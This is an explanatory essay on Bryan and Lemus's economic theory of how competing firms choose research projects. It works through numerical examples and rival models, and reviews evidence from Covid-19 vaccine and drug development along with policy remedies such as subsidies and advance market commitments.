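# Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus on the direction of innovation

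## What did Bryan and Lemus ask, and what did they find?

The direction of innovation is the choice of which research projects to pursue, rather than how much research to do. In *The direction of innovation*, the economists Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus (2017) asked whether competing firms choose well. They found that firms choose badly for two separate reasons, and that patents and prizes may fix neither problem even when they lead firms to do the right total amount of research.

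Bryan, at the University of Toronto, works mainly on the economics of innovation and has also written about open-access publishing and antitrust rules for buying startups. Lemus, at the University of Illinois, studies patents and contests, including how patent offices should examine applications that inventors have deliberately made obscure. The *Journal of Economic Theory* published their article in November 2017. The project dates from their time at Northwestern University, where both were still affiliated when Lemus presented a paper with the same title at Universidad de Chile's *Seminario Centro de Economía Aplicada (CEA)*. This account of the article relies on its abstract, their later work and other economists' descriptions.

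The rate of research is how much of it firms do, and its direction is which projects they choose. Firms can do plenty of research and still choose the wrong projects, just as a family can spend every weekend on home repairs but paint the fence while the roof leaks. To judge a direction, economists imagine a social planner who assigns researchers to projects so as to maximise total social value. The firms' direction is inefficient if the planner, with the same number of researchers, would move some of them to other projects.

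### Too little research, or too much

Most of the older theory is about the rate of innovation. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked whether perfect competition would put the right amount of resources into invention and gave three reasons why it would not.

Knowledge is cheap to pass on once it has been produced, so efficiency calls for sharing it at the cost of transmission, but at that price nobody recovers the cost of the research. Inventors also cannot collect from everyone who benefits. Arrow's example is a metal that elaborate tests show to resist high heat. Every manufacturer who uses the metal for that property is using the information, and so is the next inventor, who gets the idea of testing chemically related metals. A patent law that made all of these people pay their proper share would be unimaginably complex. Research is also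 risky, and insurance is a poor remedy because a researcher whose policy pays out on failure has less reason to succeed. A large company with many small projects can insure itself, though Arrow thought this an imperfect solution.

Arrow concluded that a free enterprise economy will underinvest in research, and that the shortfall will be worst in basic research, whose results serve only as inputs to other inventions. He also suspected a bias against major inventions, because their inventors collect a smaller share of the value. The shortfall in basic research and the bias against major inventions both concern the direction of innovation. To see how the second could arise, suppose a competitive industry makes a good for $10 a unit, and an inventor lowers the cost to $9. The inventor can charge a royalty of $1, so the price stays at $10 and the inventor collects the whole gain. Now suppose the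 invention lowers the cost to $2 instead, and the most profitable price is then $7. The inventor collects a royalty of $5 a unit, and the other $3 of the cost reduction goes to buyers through the lower price.

There are also reasons to expect too much research. *Innovation*, a 2021 survey of the field by Bryan and the economist Heidi Williams, describes two. One is the patent race, in which several firms look for the same invention and the first to find it gets the patent. In Loury's 1979 model, each firm pays for a laboratory at the outset, and firms with larger laboratories tend to find the invention sooner. Together the firms spend too much, because none of them considers how its own effort reduces the others' chances. Lee and Wilde changed the model in 1980 so that firms pay only while the race lasts, and they still found too much effort.

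Suppose an invention is worth $100 million and one laboratory has a 50 percent chance of finding it. A second laboratory raises the overall chance to 60 percent, and each laboratory then has a 30 percent chance of winning. The second laboratory can expect to win $30 million, but society gains only $10 million from its work. The other $20 million comes from the first laboratory, whose expected winnings fall from $50 million to $30 million. If the second laboratory costs $20 million to run, its owner will open it and society will be $10 million worse off. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, state the general principle that part of what an entrant earns is a loss to those already in the race.

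The other reason is business stealing. Bryan and Williams point out that a new heart drug that is only slightly better than the existing ones might capture nearly the whole market. Its maker would then earn a great deal, mostly by taking sales from other firms, but patients would gain little.

Theory alone cannot settle which side outweighs the other, but the evidence so far favours Arrow. Bryan and Williams cite work by Jones and Summers in which R&D (research and development) returns at least 20 percent to society, after adjustments for factors such as the delay before inventions spread. They also cite Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, who put the social return at no less than twice the private one. They warn that the gap between the two returns is very hard to estimate. Even a perfect estimate would leave the question of direction open, because the average return on all R&D can be high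 while a good part of the effort goes to the wrong projects. A subsidy that doubled the effort could double the misdirected part too.

### Two ways to choose the wrong project

Other economists had worried about this before Bryan and Lemus. Bryan and Williams trace the concern to Nelson, who argued in 1959 that firms neglect basic research because its uses are too broad to matter much to any one firm. Dasgupta and Maskin argued in 1987 that competing firms choose research programmes that are too similar. Acemoglu argued in 2012 that firms neglect inventions with little value to today's consumers, even when later inventors could build on them to meet future tastes.

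Bryan and Lemus added a model general enough to cover several such problems at once. In it, inventions differ in their immediate payoff, their difficulty and the further inventions they make possible. Hopenhayn and Squintani, whose own theory of the direction of innovation is a rival in some respects, call it a valuable general framework that includes many of the earlier models.

Bryan and Lemus find that firms race to discover easy but less valuable projects because they ignore how their discoveries affect rivals' prospects. This is the racing distortion. In Loury's patent race, the problem is that firms all want the same invention and spend too much on it. In Bryan and Lemus's model, competition changes which invention firms pursue, even though total spending may be exactly right.

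The two inventions must affect each other's value. For example, a drug that relieves a disease and a cure that is much harder to find are partial substitutes, meaning that each is worth less once the other exists. When most patients can live comfortably with the disease, a cure adds less value. A firm pursuing the relief drug considers its own chance of inventing it first, but not the losses its success would impose on firms working on the cure or on patients who would have been better off had the cure come first.

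The second distortion comes from underappropriation, which means that an inventor earns less than the full social value of an invention. Underappropriation alone does not necessarily change which project a firm chooses. Suppose two projects cost the same, but one is worth $100 million to society and the other $50 million. A firm that keeps 40 percent of the value of either project would earn $40 million from the first and $20 million from the second, so it picks the better one, though it may do too little research overall.

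If the firm instead keeps 20 percent of the first project's value and 80 percent of the second's, it compares $20 million with $40 million and picks the worse project. Unequal research costs can also lead it to the worse project, even when the shares are equal. Suppose the firm again keeps 40 percent of both, but the first project costs $35 million and the second $5 million. Society would net $65 million from the first and $45 million from the second. The firm would net $5 million and $15 million, so it picks the second.

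A project's social value includes the value of the later inventions it makes possible, which economists call its continuation value. Much of the underappropriation in the 2017 model arises because someone else may well make the next invention. In Bryan and Williams's summary, R&D on a project can go wrong because the inventor receives only a small part of its social value, including continuation value, or because the project is difficult and rivals race to invent easier substitutes.

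Bryan and Lemus find that competition can push firms toward inventions that are too easy or too difficult. Firms race toward easy inventions, but they also work on difficult ones because they can keep a larger share of the social value. Suppose firms could enter a field either by an easy first step, after which everyone can build on the result, or by one long leap to a finished product. Racing favours the easy step. But a firm that takes it gives its rivals an equal chance at everything that follows, while a firm that completes the leap keeps the whole gain. If the second effect is stronger, firms will attempt leaps where the planner would have had them go step by step.

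Bryan and Lemus ask in their abstract, "Is market-based innovation too radical or too incremental?" The answer depends on which inventions are within reach. A later paper, read alone, can give the impression that the market always favors quick projects. In *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022) assume in their theory that firms capture the full social value of what they invent. This rules out underappropriation so that they can study the effect of racing by itself, which is to push firms toward quick projects.

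### Inventions that nobody made

Bryan and Lemus conclude in their 2017 article that policy to correct the direction of research has to take account of the properties of inventions that firms could have discovered but did not.

Suppose two companies in different fields each patent a modest drug of the same value. The first passed over a cure that was difficult but well within its reach, while the second had nothing better to work on. A planner would have wanted only the first company to do something else, but a patent or prize whose size depends only on the drug invented rewards both companies equally. A government could adjust such rewards until firms did the optimal amount of R&D, and the first company could still be working on the wrong project.

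This requires information about inventions that do not yet exist, which is hard to get because a government cannot inspect them. Bryan and Williams describe a similar difficulty in empirical research, where economists rarely have a map of potential inventions that would show what is missing. They mention two partial exceptions in which gaps in research are visible. Scientists knew the structure of the human genome before anyone developed products from particular genes, and cancers can be classified by organ and by stage at diagnosis, but most industries have no comparable structure.

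An earlier version of the abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution printed in October 2017 when the article was still forthcoming, put the policy conclusion more strongly. In that version, common policies such as patents and prizes lead to a suboptimal direction and "may even generate lower welfare than laissez faire", meaning that they may leave society worse off than if the government had done nothing. The published abstract has only the milder statement that such policies may fail to steer firms in the efficient direction. Abstracts are often changed for reasons such as length, so the change doesn't show that Bryan and Lemus abandoned the stronger claim. Even in the earlier version, they claim only that these policies can do more harm than good, not that patents generally do.

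The description of the distortions also changed. The earlier abstract describes a "dual distortion" in which firms race toward easy projects and fail to capture the full value of their inventions. A reader could take both parts as reasons for firms to avoid hard problems. The published wording rules out that reading by stating that firms favour difficult inventions where they keep more of the value.

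The earlier abstract also lists three applications of the theory: radical versus incremental innovation, patent pools (in which several patent holders license their patents together) and the effect of trade on R&D. The published abstract does not list them, though it includes a question about radical and incremental innovation. According to Hopenhayn and Squintani, Bryan and Lemus use the framework to work out when small steps are better than large ones, and show that strong rights for "pioneer patents", the patents on inventions that open up a field, may distort the direction of firms' research.

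## Why would competing firms choose the wrong project?

The 2022 model by Bryan and colleagues shows the racing distortion with only two projects and inventors who earn the full value of what they invent. The model builds on Bryan and Lemus's 2017 article, and both of the main conditions below come from results in that article, according to the 2022 appendix.

### Two projects and a race

In an epidemic, firms can work on a vaccine (project A) or a drug that treats the disease (project B). The vaccine is worth more but is harder to find. Each project has two possible payoffs: its invention is worth π1 if it comes first and π2 if the other invention already exists.

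In Bryan and colleagues' example, the vaccine and the drug are partial substitutes, so each is worth less if it comes second. The vaccine is worth 10 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, while the drug is worth 6 or 3. Developing the vaccine first therefore gives a total of 10 + 3 = 13, and developing the drug first gives 6 + 5 = 11.

Each project also has a success rate, λ. A firm working full time on a project finishes it after 1/λ years on average, and three firms on the same project finish it three times as fast. N is the number of firms. The discount rate, r, measures how quickly a payoff loses value when it is delayed.

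The example does not include success rates or a discount rate, so the values here are illustrative: yearly success rates of λA = 1 for the vaccine and λB = 2 for the drug, and a yearly discount rate of r = 0.5. A firm working alone would take a year on average to find the vaccine and six months to find the drug.

Firms can move their effort between projects at any time and at no cost. Once either invention exists, they all turn to the other one.

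### What the planner would do

A planner in this model always assigns all the firms to one project, because doubling the effort on a project doubles its success rate.

Suppose three firms find the vaccine first. Society gets 10 at once and can expect the drug later. Call the total PA:

PA = π1A + [NλB / (r + NλB)] × π2B = 10 + (6 / 6.5) × 3 = 12.77

The fraction is the discount for waiting for the drug. If the drug comes first, the same calculation gives PB = 6 + (3 / 3.5) × 5 = 10.29.

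The planner must also discount for the wait until the first invention. Starting with the vaccine is then worth (3 / 3.5) × 12.77 = 10.95, and starting with the drug is worth (6 / 6.5) × 10.29 = 9.49. With two firms, the values are (2 / 2.5) × 12.67 = 10.13 and (4 / 4.5) × 10 = 8.89. The planner wants the vaccine first in both cases.

Bryan and colleagues write the planner's rule this way. Work on A first if and only if

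λA × PA ≥ λB × PB − [N(λB − λA) / (r + NλA)] × λA × PA

The left side is the rate at which a firm working on the vaccine produces social value, and the first term on the right is the same rate for the drug. With three firms, the drug looks far better on this measure, at 20.57 against 12.77 for the vaccine.

The subtracted term corrects for the drug's speed. Any first discovery uses up the prospect the firms started with, which is worth 10.95 if they start with the vaccine. Work on the drug uses it up faster, so the planner subtracts the difference in success rates, which is 1, times 10.95. That leaves 9.63 for the drug, well below 12.77.

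### What the firms would do

A firm that makes the first invention keeps its whole immediate payoff, but all N firms then compete for the other invention, and each has only a 1/N chance of getting it. If three firms all work on the vaccine, each can expect a third of 10.95, or 3.65.

Now let one of them switch to the drug. It finds the drug at a rate of 2, while its two rivals find the vaccine at a combined rate of 2. If the switcher succeeds first, it gets 6 plus a one-third chance at the vaccine, worth 1.43, for a total of 7.43. If a rival succeeds first, the switcher still has a one-third chance at the drug, worth 0.92. Its expected payoff is

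(2 × 7.43 + 2 × 0.92) / (0.5 + 2 + 2) = 16.70 / 4.5 = 3.71

That is more than 3.65, so the firm switches. With two firms, staying on the vaccine gives each firm 10.13 / 2 = 5.07. Switching gives (2 × 8 + 1 × 1.33) / (0.5 + 1 + 2) = 4.95, so neither firm switches.

| Firms | Social value, vaccine first | Social value, drug first | One firm's payoff if all work on the vaccine | Its payoff if it alone switches to the drug |
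|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.13 | 8.89 | 5.07 | 4.95 |
| 3 | 10.95 | 9.49 | 3.65 | 3.71 |

With three firms, each does better by choosing the drug, whatever the other two do. All three therefore choose the drug and expect a payoff of 3.16 each, which is less than if they had all chosen the vaccine.

Two firms can keep to the vaccine, but nothing guarantees that they will. If both are already on the drug, each expects 4.44, and a firm that moved to the vaccine alone would expect 4.38. Bryan and colleagues' condition tells us only when an equilibrium with everyone on the vaccine exists, meaning that no firm would gain by leaving it alone. The condition is

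λA × PA ≥ λB × PB − [N(λB − λA) / (r + NλA)] × λA × PA + (N − 1)(λB × π1B − λA × π1A)

The last term is the racing distortion, and everything before it is the planner's rule. The distortion term compares the two projects' flow payoffs. A project's flow payoff is its immediate payoff times its success rate, which is 2 × 6 = 12 for the drug and 1 × 10 = 10 for the vaccine.

The factor N − 1 appears because a firm gives the immediate payoff N times as much weight, relative to the future, as the planner does. The planner counts the immediate payoff and the later invention equally, while a firm keeps all of the immediate payoff but expects only 1/N of what follows. With two firms, the distortion adds 1 × 2 = 2 to the right side, which rises from 9.87 to 11.87 and stays below the 12.67 on the left. With three firms, it adds 2 × 2 = 4, which raises the right side from 9.63 to 13.63. That exceeds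 the 12.77 on the left, so the firms no longer follow the efficient plan.

The drug's inventor receives 6, which is what the drug adds when nothing else exists. But the drug also cuts the value of a future vaccine from 10 to 5.

If the firm that switched finds the drug first, its prospects rise from 3.65 to 7.43, a gain of 3.78. Each of its two rivals sees its prospects fall from 3.65 to 1.43, so together they lose 4.44. Society would be better off by 0.66 if nobody had found the drug yet and all three firms were still looking for the vaccine.

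### More money, more firms, worse projects

If all payoffs double and the number of firms stays the same, both sides of the condition double and no firm changes project. Higher payoffs change the direction of research only by attracting more firms.

Suppose entering the race costs 4. At the original payoffs, two firms enter, and both can work on the vaccine. A third firm would expect only 3.16, so it stays out. If all payoffs then rise by half, a first vaccine is worth 15 and a first drug 9. A third firm can now expect 4.75 and enters, but a fourth stays out because its entry would push the expected payoff below 4. With three firms in the race, all of them work on the drug. Raising the payoffs, including the vaccine's, therefore leaves no firm working on the vaccine.

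At the old payoffs, two firms worked on the vaccine and produced 10.13 − 8 = 2.13 after entry costs. At the new payoffs, three firms work on the drug and produce 14.24 − 12 = 2.24 after entry costs. If the original two firms had stayed on the vaccine, they would have produced 7.20 after entry costs at the new payoffs.

Adding firms strengthens the planner's preference for the vaccine, because with enough researchers both inventions come quickly and only their order matters. The firms' incentives move the other way, since each firm has a smaller chance of making the second invention. In this example, the planner's margin in favour of the vaccine stays below 4 however many firms enter, while the racing term grows by 2 with each additional firm. The high discount rate doesn't explain the result, since at 5 percent the vaccine plan still holds with two firms and narrowly fails with three.

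Bryan and colleagues also show that a large enough rise in payoffs brings in too many firms. Each entrant helps the others somewhat, because the first invention comes sooner and everyone can start on the next one. But it also takes part of their expected earnings, and when payoffs are large, this loss outweighs the benefit. The result on direction still holds if firms earn only a fraction of the social value. Fewer firms then enter at any given payoff, but a large enough rise still brings in too many.

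A large non-profit can also be a rival. If it joins the race for the vaccine, it may push commercial firms toward the drug.

There is some independent evidence that promising projects attract more competitors and that competition makes researchers rush. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biology, where scientists compete to be the first to publish a protein's structure. Structures with more scientific potential drew more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs make them less focused on publishing first. The study shows scientists doing worse work on the same project when they rush, but it does not show them switching to an easier one.

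### A rival account

In Hopenhayn and Squintani's theory, the problem seems to be the opposite, because competition puts too many researchers into "hot" areas, the ones with the highest returns.

Their simplest example has two researchers and two problems, worth 3 and 1. One researcher working on a problem has a 37.5 percent chance of solving it, and two have a 50 percent chance. A second researcher on the valuable problem adds 12.5 percentage points, or 0.375 in expected value. She would add the same amount by working alone on the lesser problem. But if she joins the valuable problem, she gets half of its expected value of 1.5, or 0.75, much of which her colleague would otherwise have received.

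With only one period, the planner is indifferent between splitting the two researchers and putting both on the valuable problem. With two periods, she would split them at first, because the valuable problem can still be solved later if it isn't solved right away. Splitting them at first gives a total of 2.55, against 2.50 for putting both on the valuable problem. Competing researchers both choose the valuable problem anyway, because each expects 1.25 from joining the other there and only 0.90 from working elsewhere.

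The cost of switching projects makes the crowding worse. When one researcher solves a problem, everyone else working on it has to pay to start on something new. The winner ignores this cost, which grows with the number of researchers who have to switch.

Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that competition leads researchers to tackle good problems too soon. In a rough calculation based on estimates of patent values, competition delivers only about 28 percent of the best achievable value at one assumed moving cost. The figure falls to about 17 percent as the cost approaches zero, because easier movement encourages more crowding. Yet in their model with a fixed set of problems, the distortion disappears when moving is completely free and researchers do not get in each other's way, so I would not rely on percentages this close to such an abrupt change.

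The two theories differ in what they assume about researchers. In Bryan and Lemus's model, moving between projects is free and nobody duplicates anyone else's work, so the planner puts everyone on the best project. Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that the distortion in their own model may not arise under those assumptions. Their model fixes the total number of researchers, so there can be too many in one area but never too many overall, whereas the 2022 model lets firms enter. In their basic model, solving one problem does not reduce the value of the others, so the losses fall on people working on the same problem, not on people looking for a substitute.

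The two theories disagree less than they seem to about which projects attract too much effort. Hopenhayn and Squintani measure an area's return by the value of the invention times its ease of discovery, minus the cost of the research. An area can therefore be hot because its problems are easy, and they say their theory is consistent with a bias toward small inventions and "low-hanging fruit". If we ignore research costs, the drug is the hot project in the example above, with a flow payoff of 12 against 10, so both theories imply too much work on the drug.

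The two theories disagree when the most valuable project is also quick. Suppose the vaccine were as easy to find as the drug, so that its flow payoff was 20. In the two-project model, everyone would work on the vaccine, as the planner would want. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's theory, too many researchers could still work on it. Crowding around a major breakthrough would therefore fit their theory better than it would fit the racing distortion.

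### How much depends on the assumptions?

The racing distortion arises only when the two inventions are partial substitutes, so that the quick invention reduces the value of the better one. If the vaccine were worth 10 and the drug 6 regardless of which came first, both orders would give a total of 16, and only delay would matter. The planner and the firms would then both start with the drug, because it has the higher flow payoff.

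In this example, the distortion also depends partly on firms being free to switch projects. Suppose instead that each firm had to commit to one project for good, and had to stop if another firm completed it. With three firms and the same illustrative numbers, the best division would be two on the vaccine and one on the drug, and the firms would choose that division themselves. The firm on the drug expects 3.73 and would get 2.86 by switching to the vaccine, while each firm on the vaccine expects 3.11 and would get 2.42 by switching to the drug. With five firms, the distortion returns, because two would choose the drug while the planner would assign only one to it.

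The simple model also assumes that firms are identical, which real firms are not. Bryan and colleagues drop this assumption in the empirical part of their paper, where firms differ in their experience and in the cost of each project. When many firms have entered and nobody has yet invented anything, each firm's expected payoff is small, so differences in cost decide what it works on. A lower cost on one project gives both the firm and the planner a reason to prefer it. In the three-firm example, switching to the drug gains a firm only 0.06, so a vaccine specialist that would save 0.10 by staying with vaccines would not switch. Entry may therefore do less damage in a field full of specialists than the simple model implies.

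The simple model also assumes that each inventor receives a lump sum that later inventions do not affect. In an appendix, Bryan and colleagues instead assume that the first inventor earns a stream of income that changes when the second invention arrives. The distortion still grows with the number of firms, but it levels off because, with many rivals, the next invention interrupts the winner's income sooner, which makes being first less attractive.

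The model also assumes that firms know how valuable and how difficult each project is, which is harder to defend. In the model, a firm that has searched for ten years without success has the same chance of finding the vaccine next week as a firm that started today. Real researchers would begin to suspect a dead end. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) studies two firms that can run into dead ends and keep them secret, because each benefits when its rival wastes time. The firms repeat each other's failures and give up on the risky project too early. Secrecy is therefore another reason why difficult projects may get too little work, and it could have this effect even if no firm was racing toward an easier substitute.

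In *The road not taken*, Letina (2016) found that more intense competition increases the variety of projects that firms develop, and that a merger reduces it. Hopenhayn and Squintani classify that work as being about different approaches to the same invention. Letina's result is therefore compatible with Bryan and Lemus's, because firms could try many routes to a drug while neglecting the vaccine.

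In a newer model, Llambias and Murphy's *Research Races* (2026), two firms choose how hard to work and whether to pursue small improvements, which take one breakthrough and face no competition, or a radical invention, which takes two. A firm that has made the first breakthrough can bring it to market immediately to get ahead of its rival, but this lets the rival catch up. If the second breakthrough is not worth much by itself, competition may then stop research on the radical invention halfway, even though the firm chose the right project.

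## Which policies could correct the direction, and what does the Covid-19 evidence show?

Paying more for every invention does not correct the direction of research, and it can make the problem worse by attracting more firms. Bryan and colleagues raise this objection to general research subsidies and to patent buyouts, in which a government buys a patent so that customers don't have to pay a monopoly price. Buyouts attract more firms because they make invention more profitable.

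A bonus for the vaccine alone can restore the efficient choice. In the three-firm example, which is our own illustration and uses the same made-up success rates as before, suppose the government adds a bonus to the vaccine's payoff of 10 if the vaccine comes first. If all three firms work on the vaccine, each can expect a third of the bonus, or about 29 percent after discounting for the wait. Without the bonus, a firm gains 0.06 by switching to the drug, so a bonus of about 0.22 is enough to keep it on the vaccine. That bonus is enough only if the firms are already working on the vaccine or expect each other to. If all three were working on the drug, the bonus would have to reach about 0.77 before any of them would switch alone.

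Suppose the drug becomes easier to find, and its yearly success rate rises from 2 to 3. The vaccine is as valuable and as difficult as before, and the planner still wants it first. But the bonus needed to keep firms working on the vaccine rises from 0.22 to about 2.55. A government that knew only about the vaccine could not tell which bonus to pay. This is why Bryan and Lemus say that policy has to take account of inventions that firms could have made but didn't.

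In this example, making the bonus too large doesn't distort the direction of research, because the planner wants every firm to work on the vaccine anyway. If firms differed in their skills, too large a bonus could pull good drug researchers into vaccine work.

*Patents’ “Self-Consistency” Question*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, is less critical of patents. It uses a different model of a patent race, with a big invention that is hard to make and a small one that is easy. Suppose the big one is worth $60 million and the small one $10 million. With the essay's probabilities, the first investor to pursue the big invention can expect $6 million before costs, the second $4.5 million and the third $4 million. The third would do slightly better pursuing the small invention alone, with an expected return of $4.1 million. That choice is also better for society, because a third investor would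 add only $3 million to the expected value of the big project.

In that part of the essay, however, the small invention does not reduce the value of the big one, so the racing distortion cannot arise. The essay separately considers patents on small inventions that let their owners demand payment from whoever makes the big one. These patents do reduce the big invention's value, and the essay finds that they are the greater danger.

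### The Covid-19 race

Bryan and colleagues tested their theory on 347 drug projects from the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic. They ended the sample in mid-June 2020 because governments began spending heavily on vaccines in particular in late May, through programmes such as Operation Warp Speed in the United States.

Vaccines made up 46 percent of the projects that firms started before 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and 19 percent of those they started afterwards. Their share fell because work on other drugs grew much faster. Firms entered at a rate of about one every two days before the declaration and more than three a day after it, so the number of new vaccine projects per day still more than doubled.

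Part of the fall in the vaccine share came from the arrival of less experienced firms. Bryan and colleagues count a firm as experienced if it had already worked on both a vaccine and a drug for an infectious disease. Experienced firms made up 45 percent of entrants before the declaration and 19 percent after it. But they also shifted away from vaccines, which were 19 of their 25 projects before the declaration and 28 of their 55 after it. The sample is small, and once Bryan and colleagues control for the firms' age and size, the shift is significant only at the 10 percent level. Public money is an unlikely cause, since by June governments had pledged about as much to vaccines as to everything else.

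The theory predicts a fall in the vaccine share when competition increases, but such a fall could have other causes. To separate the possible causes, Bryan and colleagues built a structural model, meaning they assumed how firms make decisions and then looked for the payoffs and costs that best reproduce the firms' actual choices.

In the model, firms arrive one at a time, see how many others are working on vaccines and on other drugs, and commit to one of the two. They consider the likely payoff, their own costs and the rivals who may arrive later. The race ends when any firm succeeds. The success rates come from the history of drugs for infectious diseases, in which vaccines took longer than other drugs. The value of a vaccine is inferred from the firms' choices. Many chose vaccines despite the delay and the competition, so they must have expected a large payoff. A vaccine's estimated value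 is 40.6 times that of another drug, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 15.3.

The planner in the model can change what firms work on, but not how many enter or when. Bryan and colleagues assume that an invention is worth 2.7 times as much to society as to its inventor. The table shows how many of the 347 firms would work on vaccines under different conditions.

| Scenario | Firms working on vaccines |
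|---|---|
| Market | 81 |
| Planner | 140 |
| Market, if firms earn the full social value | 134 |
| The same, if firms expect entry to stay at its early, slow rate | 166 |
| The same, if firms expect the later, fast rate from the start | 108 |

The planner would put 74 percent more firms on vaccines than the market did. Paying firms the full social value would close about nine-tenths of this gap, the part caused by underappropriation. Underappropriation works here through unequal research costs, because vaccines cost inexperienced firms more to develop. Racing accounts for the remaining six firms.

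Bryan and colleagues also compared novel drugs with repurposed ones, which already existed for other diseases. The planner would move 28 more firms to novel drugs, an increase of 17 percent. Full payment would move about 18 of them, and racing accounts for the remaining 34 percent of the gap. But there are good reasons to try existing drugs first. *Drug Repurposing for Prevention and Treatment of COVID-19* points out that they can sometimes skip the first two phases of clinical trials and already have supply chains. The model accounts for the greater speed of repurposed drugs, but not for the possibility that firms expected a new drug to arrive too late to help in the pandemic.

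The figure of a tenth understates how much firms' beliefs about competition matter. If firms earned the full social value and expected few rivals, 166 of them would work on vaccines, more than the planner wants. If they had expected the later rush from the beginning, only 108 would. It was therefore lucky that many of the most experienced vaccine developers had chosen their projects before the rush.

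Racing also works somewhat differently in the estimated model than in the two-project theory, where firms race toward the drug because it has the higher flow payoff. In the estimated model, the vaccine's flow payoff is about 30 times the drug's, and firms choose other drugs mainly because these are cheaper for them to develop. The distortion remains because a successful drug ends the race for everyone, including the firms working on vaccines, and the firm that finds it ignores their loss. The Covid-19 estimates support the general idea that firms neglect their effect on rivals, but they don't test the exact condition in the theory.

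To test whether firms think about their rivals in this way, Bryan and colleagues compared their model with one in which each firm behaves as if nobody else will ever enter. The second model's average squared error was 2.6 times as high, and it did worst on the early entrants. The two models make similar predictions later on, when costs determine what firms work on.

Some evidence also comes from a mentoring programme for 65 science startups in 2020. One had a vaccine technique that a former head of a large government health body considered far superior to its competitors. By August, half a dozen mentors had told the company that the field was too crowded and advised it to leave Covid-19 or license its technology to a firm that was further ahead. Another startup, which had a quick and accurate sensor for pathogens on surfaces, dropped its Covid-19 work because easier products such as strong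 cleaners would reach the market first. The second case is closer to the theory because the cleaners are a partial substitute for the sensor. Neither company switched to a product that was quicker to develop.

### Joint ventures, subsidies and commitments

Bryan and colleagues propose three remedies. One is to let competitors form joint ventures for difficult projects, as Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline did for a Covid-19 vaccine in April 2020. If all three firms in our example shared their earnings equally, each would expect 3.65 from starting with the vaccine and 3.16 from starting with the drug, so they would start with the vaccine. If only two joined, the third would still switch to the drug, but the partners would stay on the vaccine, so even a partial venture can help. However, a joint venture among hundreds of firms would be hard to organise, and competition authorities have reasons to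 be wary of them.

A directed subsidy pays firms for working on the harder project, whether or not they succeed. In the Covid-19 model, the efficient subsidy is 0.303 units for each firm that chooses a vaccine, where one unit is the private value of a non-vaccine drug. For about 140 firms, that comes to 42.56 units.

The third remedy is an advance market commitment. Bryan and colleagues simulated one that pays the full social value of the first invention to whoever makes it. It brings 134 firms to vaccines, as in the table. If the government makes this promise for vaccines only, the number rises to 136. To reach 140, the government has to promise 2.85 times the vaccine's private value, or 115.81 units.

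Yet in the theoretical part of their paper, Bryan and colleagues say that a commitment can remove the distortion completely. That commitment pays a vaccine's original value even if a drug has appeared first. The one in their simulation pays nothing for a vaccine that comes second, so a firm working on a vaccine can still lose the whole payment if a drug is developed quickly.

In the version of our example where firms commit to one project for good, the planner wants four of the five firms on the vaccine and one on the drug. Each vaccine firm expects 1.88 but would get 2.13 by choosing the drug instead. If the government guarantees 10 for the vaccine whenever it arrives, the firm expects 2.22 and stays with the vaccine. Guaranteeing 10 only if the vaccine comes first would change nothing, because a first vaccine is already worth 10.

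The guarantee can backfire if firms are free to switch. In the three-firm example, a firm that finds the drug can then join the race for a vaccine still worth 10, so switching to the drug is worth 4.35 to a firm instead of 3.71, while staying on the vaccine is still worth 3.65. Bryan and colleagues worry instead that firms will abandon the vaccine for other work once a drug exists. A guarantee helps with that, but it does not always get the vaccine made first.

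They conclude that directed subsidies are much cheaper than commitments, but the two totals are not comparable. The commitment's 115.81 units are the whole prize, including the 40.6 that the vaccine would have earned anyway, and the government pays only if a vaccine comes first. With the model's success rates and the planner's mix of firms, the chance of that is about one in three. The expected cost is then about 38 units, or about 25 counting only the addition to the market payoff, and both are below the subsidy's 42.56. This calculation is rough, and the mix of firms would change as more entered, but it makes me doubt that the subsidy is cheaper.

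The subsidy may also pay for research that firms only pretend to do. Bryan and Williams cite a study of a Chinese tax cut for firms that spent enough on research, which found that about a quarter of the reported increase in research spending was ordinary spending relabeled as research. A firm could likewise open a token vaccine project to collect a subsidy. A commitment avoids this problem because it pays only for results.

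### How solid are the estimates?

The choice of 2.7 as the multiplier matters most. If inventions were worth no more to society than to their inventors, the gap would almost disappear, with the planner putting 81.5 firms on vaccines and the market 80.8. The multiplier comes from a rough 1998 estimate by the economist Michael Kremer, who assumed that people's willingness to pay for medical treatment is proportional to their income. It is probably too low for a pandemic vaccine, which also protects people who don't take it. If vaccines earned their inventors a smaller share of their social value than other drugs did, the true gap would be larger, and underappropriation would account for more of it.

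The assumed difficulty of vaccines is also open to question. According to IZA World of Labor's *What does Covid-19 research and development response tell about innovation*, the fastest vaccine before Covid-19 had taken four years, yet several had proved highly effective by the end of 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech announced their successful trial 343 days after the start of the outbreak. Firms may have known early on that the new methods were fast. Bryan and colleagues reply that the analysis depends on what firms believed when they chose their projects, and that history is the best guide to those beliefs. They also repeated the analysis with both success rates 50 percent higher, which raised racing's share of the gap to about 15 percent. But if firms believed that vaccines in particular had become easier, the difference in speed that drives the distortion would have been smaller.

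The assumption that the race ends with the first invention is wrong for Covid-19. *Challenges for Drug Repurposing in the COVID-19 Pandemic Era* reports that the search for other treatments continued after remdesivir was approved. Vaccine developers carried on too, and second vaccines were still valuable. Moderna's market value rose by $10.1 billion on 30 November 2020, when it announced its full trial results, three weeks after Pfizer and BioNTech's success. Bryan and colleagues therefore tried a version in which one more invention can follow. By their figures, racing accounts for about 8 percent of the gap if the second invention keeps a tenth of its value, and about 14 percent if it keeps half. The estimate of roughly a tenth holds up fairly well in these checks, although they all use the same multiplier.

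The data may also understate the work on vaccines. On 20 April 2020, the database that Bryan and colleagues used listed 51 candidate vaccines and 170 drug treatments, while a public tracker run by the Milken Institute, a think tank, listed 92 vaccines and 146 treatments. Vaccines were 23 percent of the first list and 39 percent of the second. Bryan and colleagues stuck with their database because it allowed comparisons with earlier epidemics.

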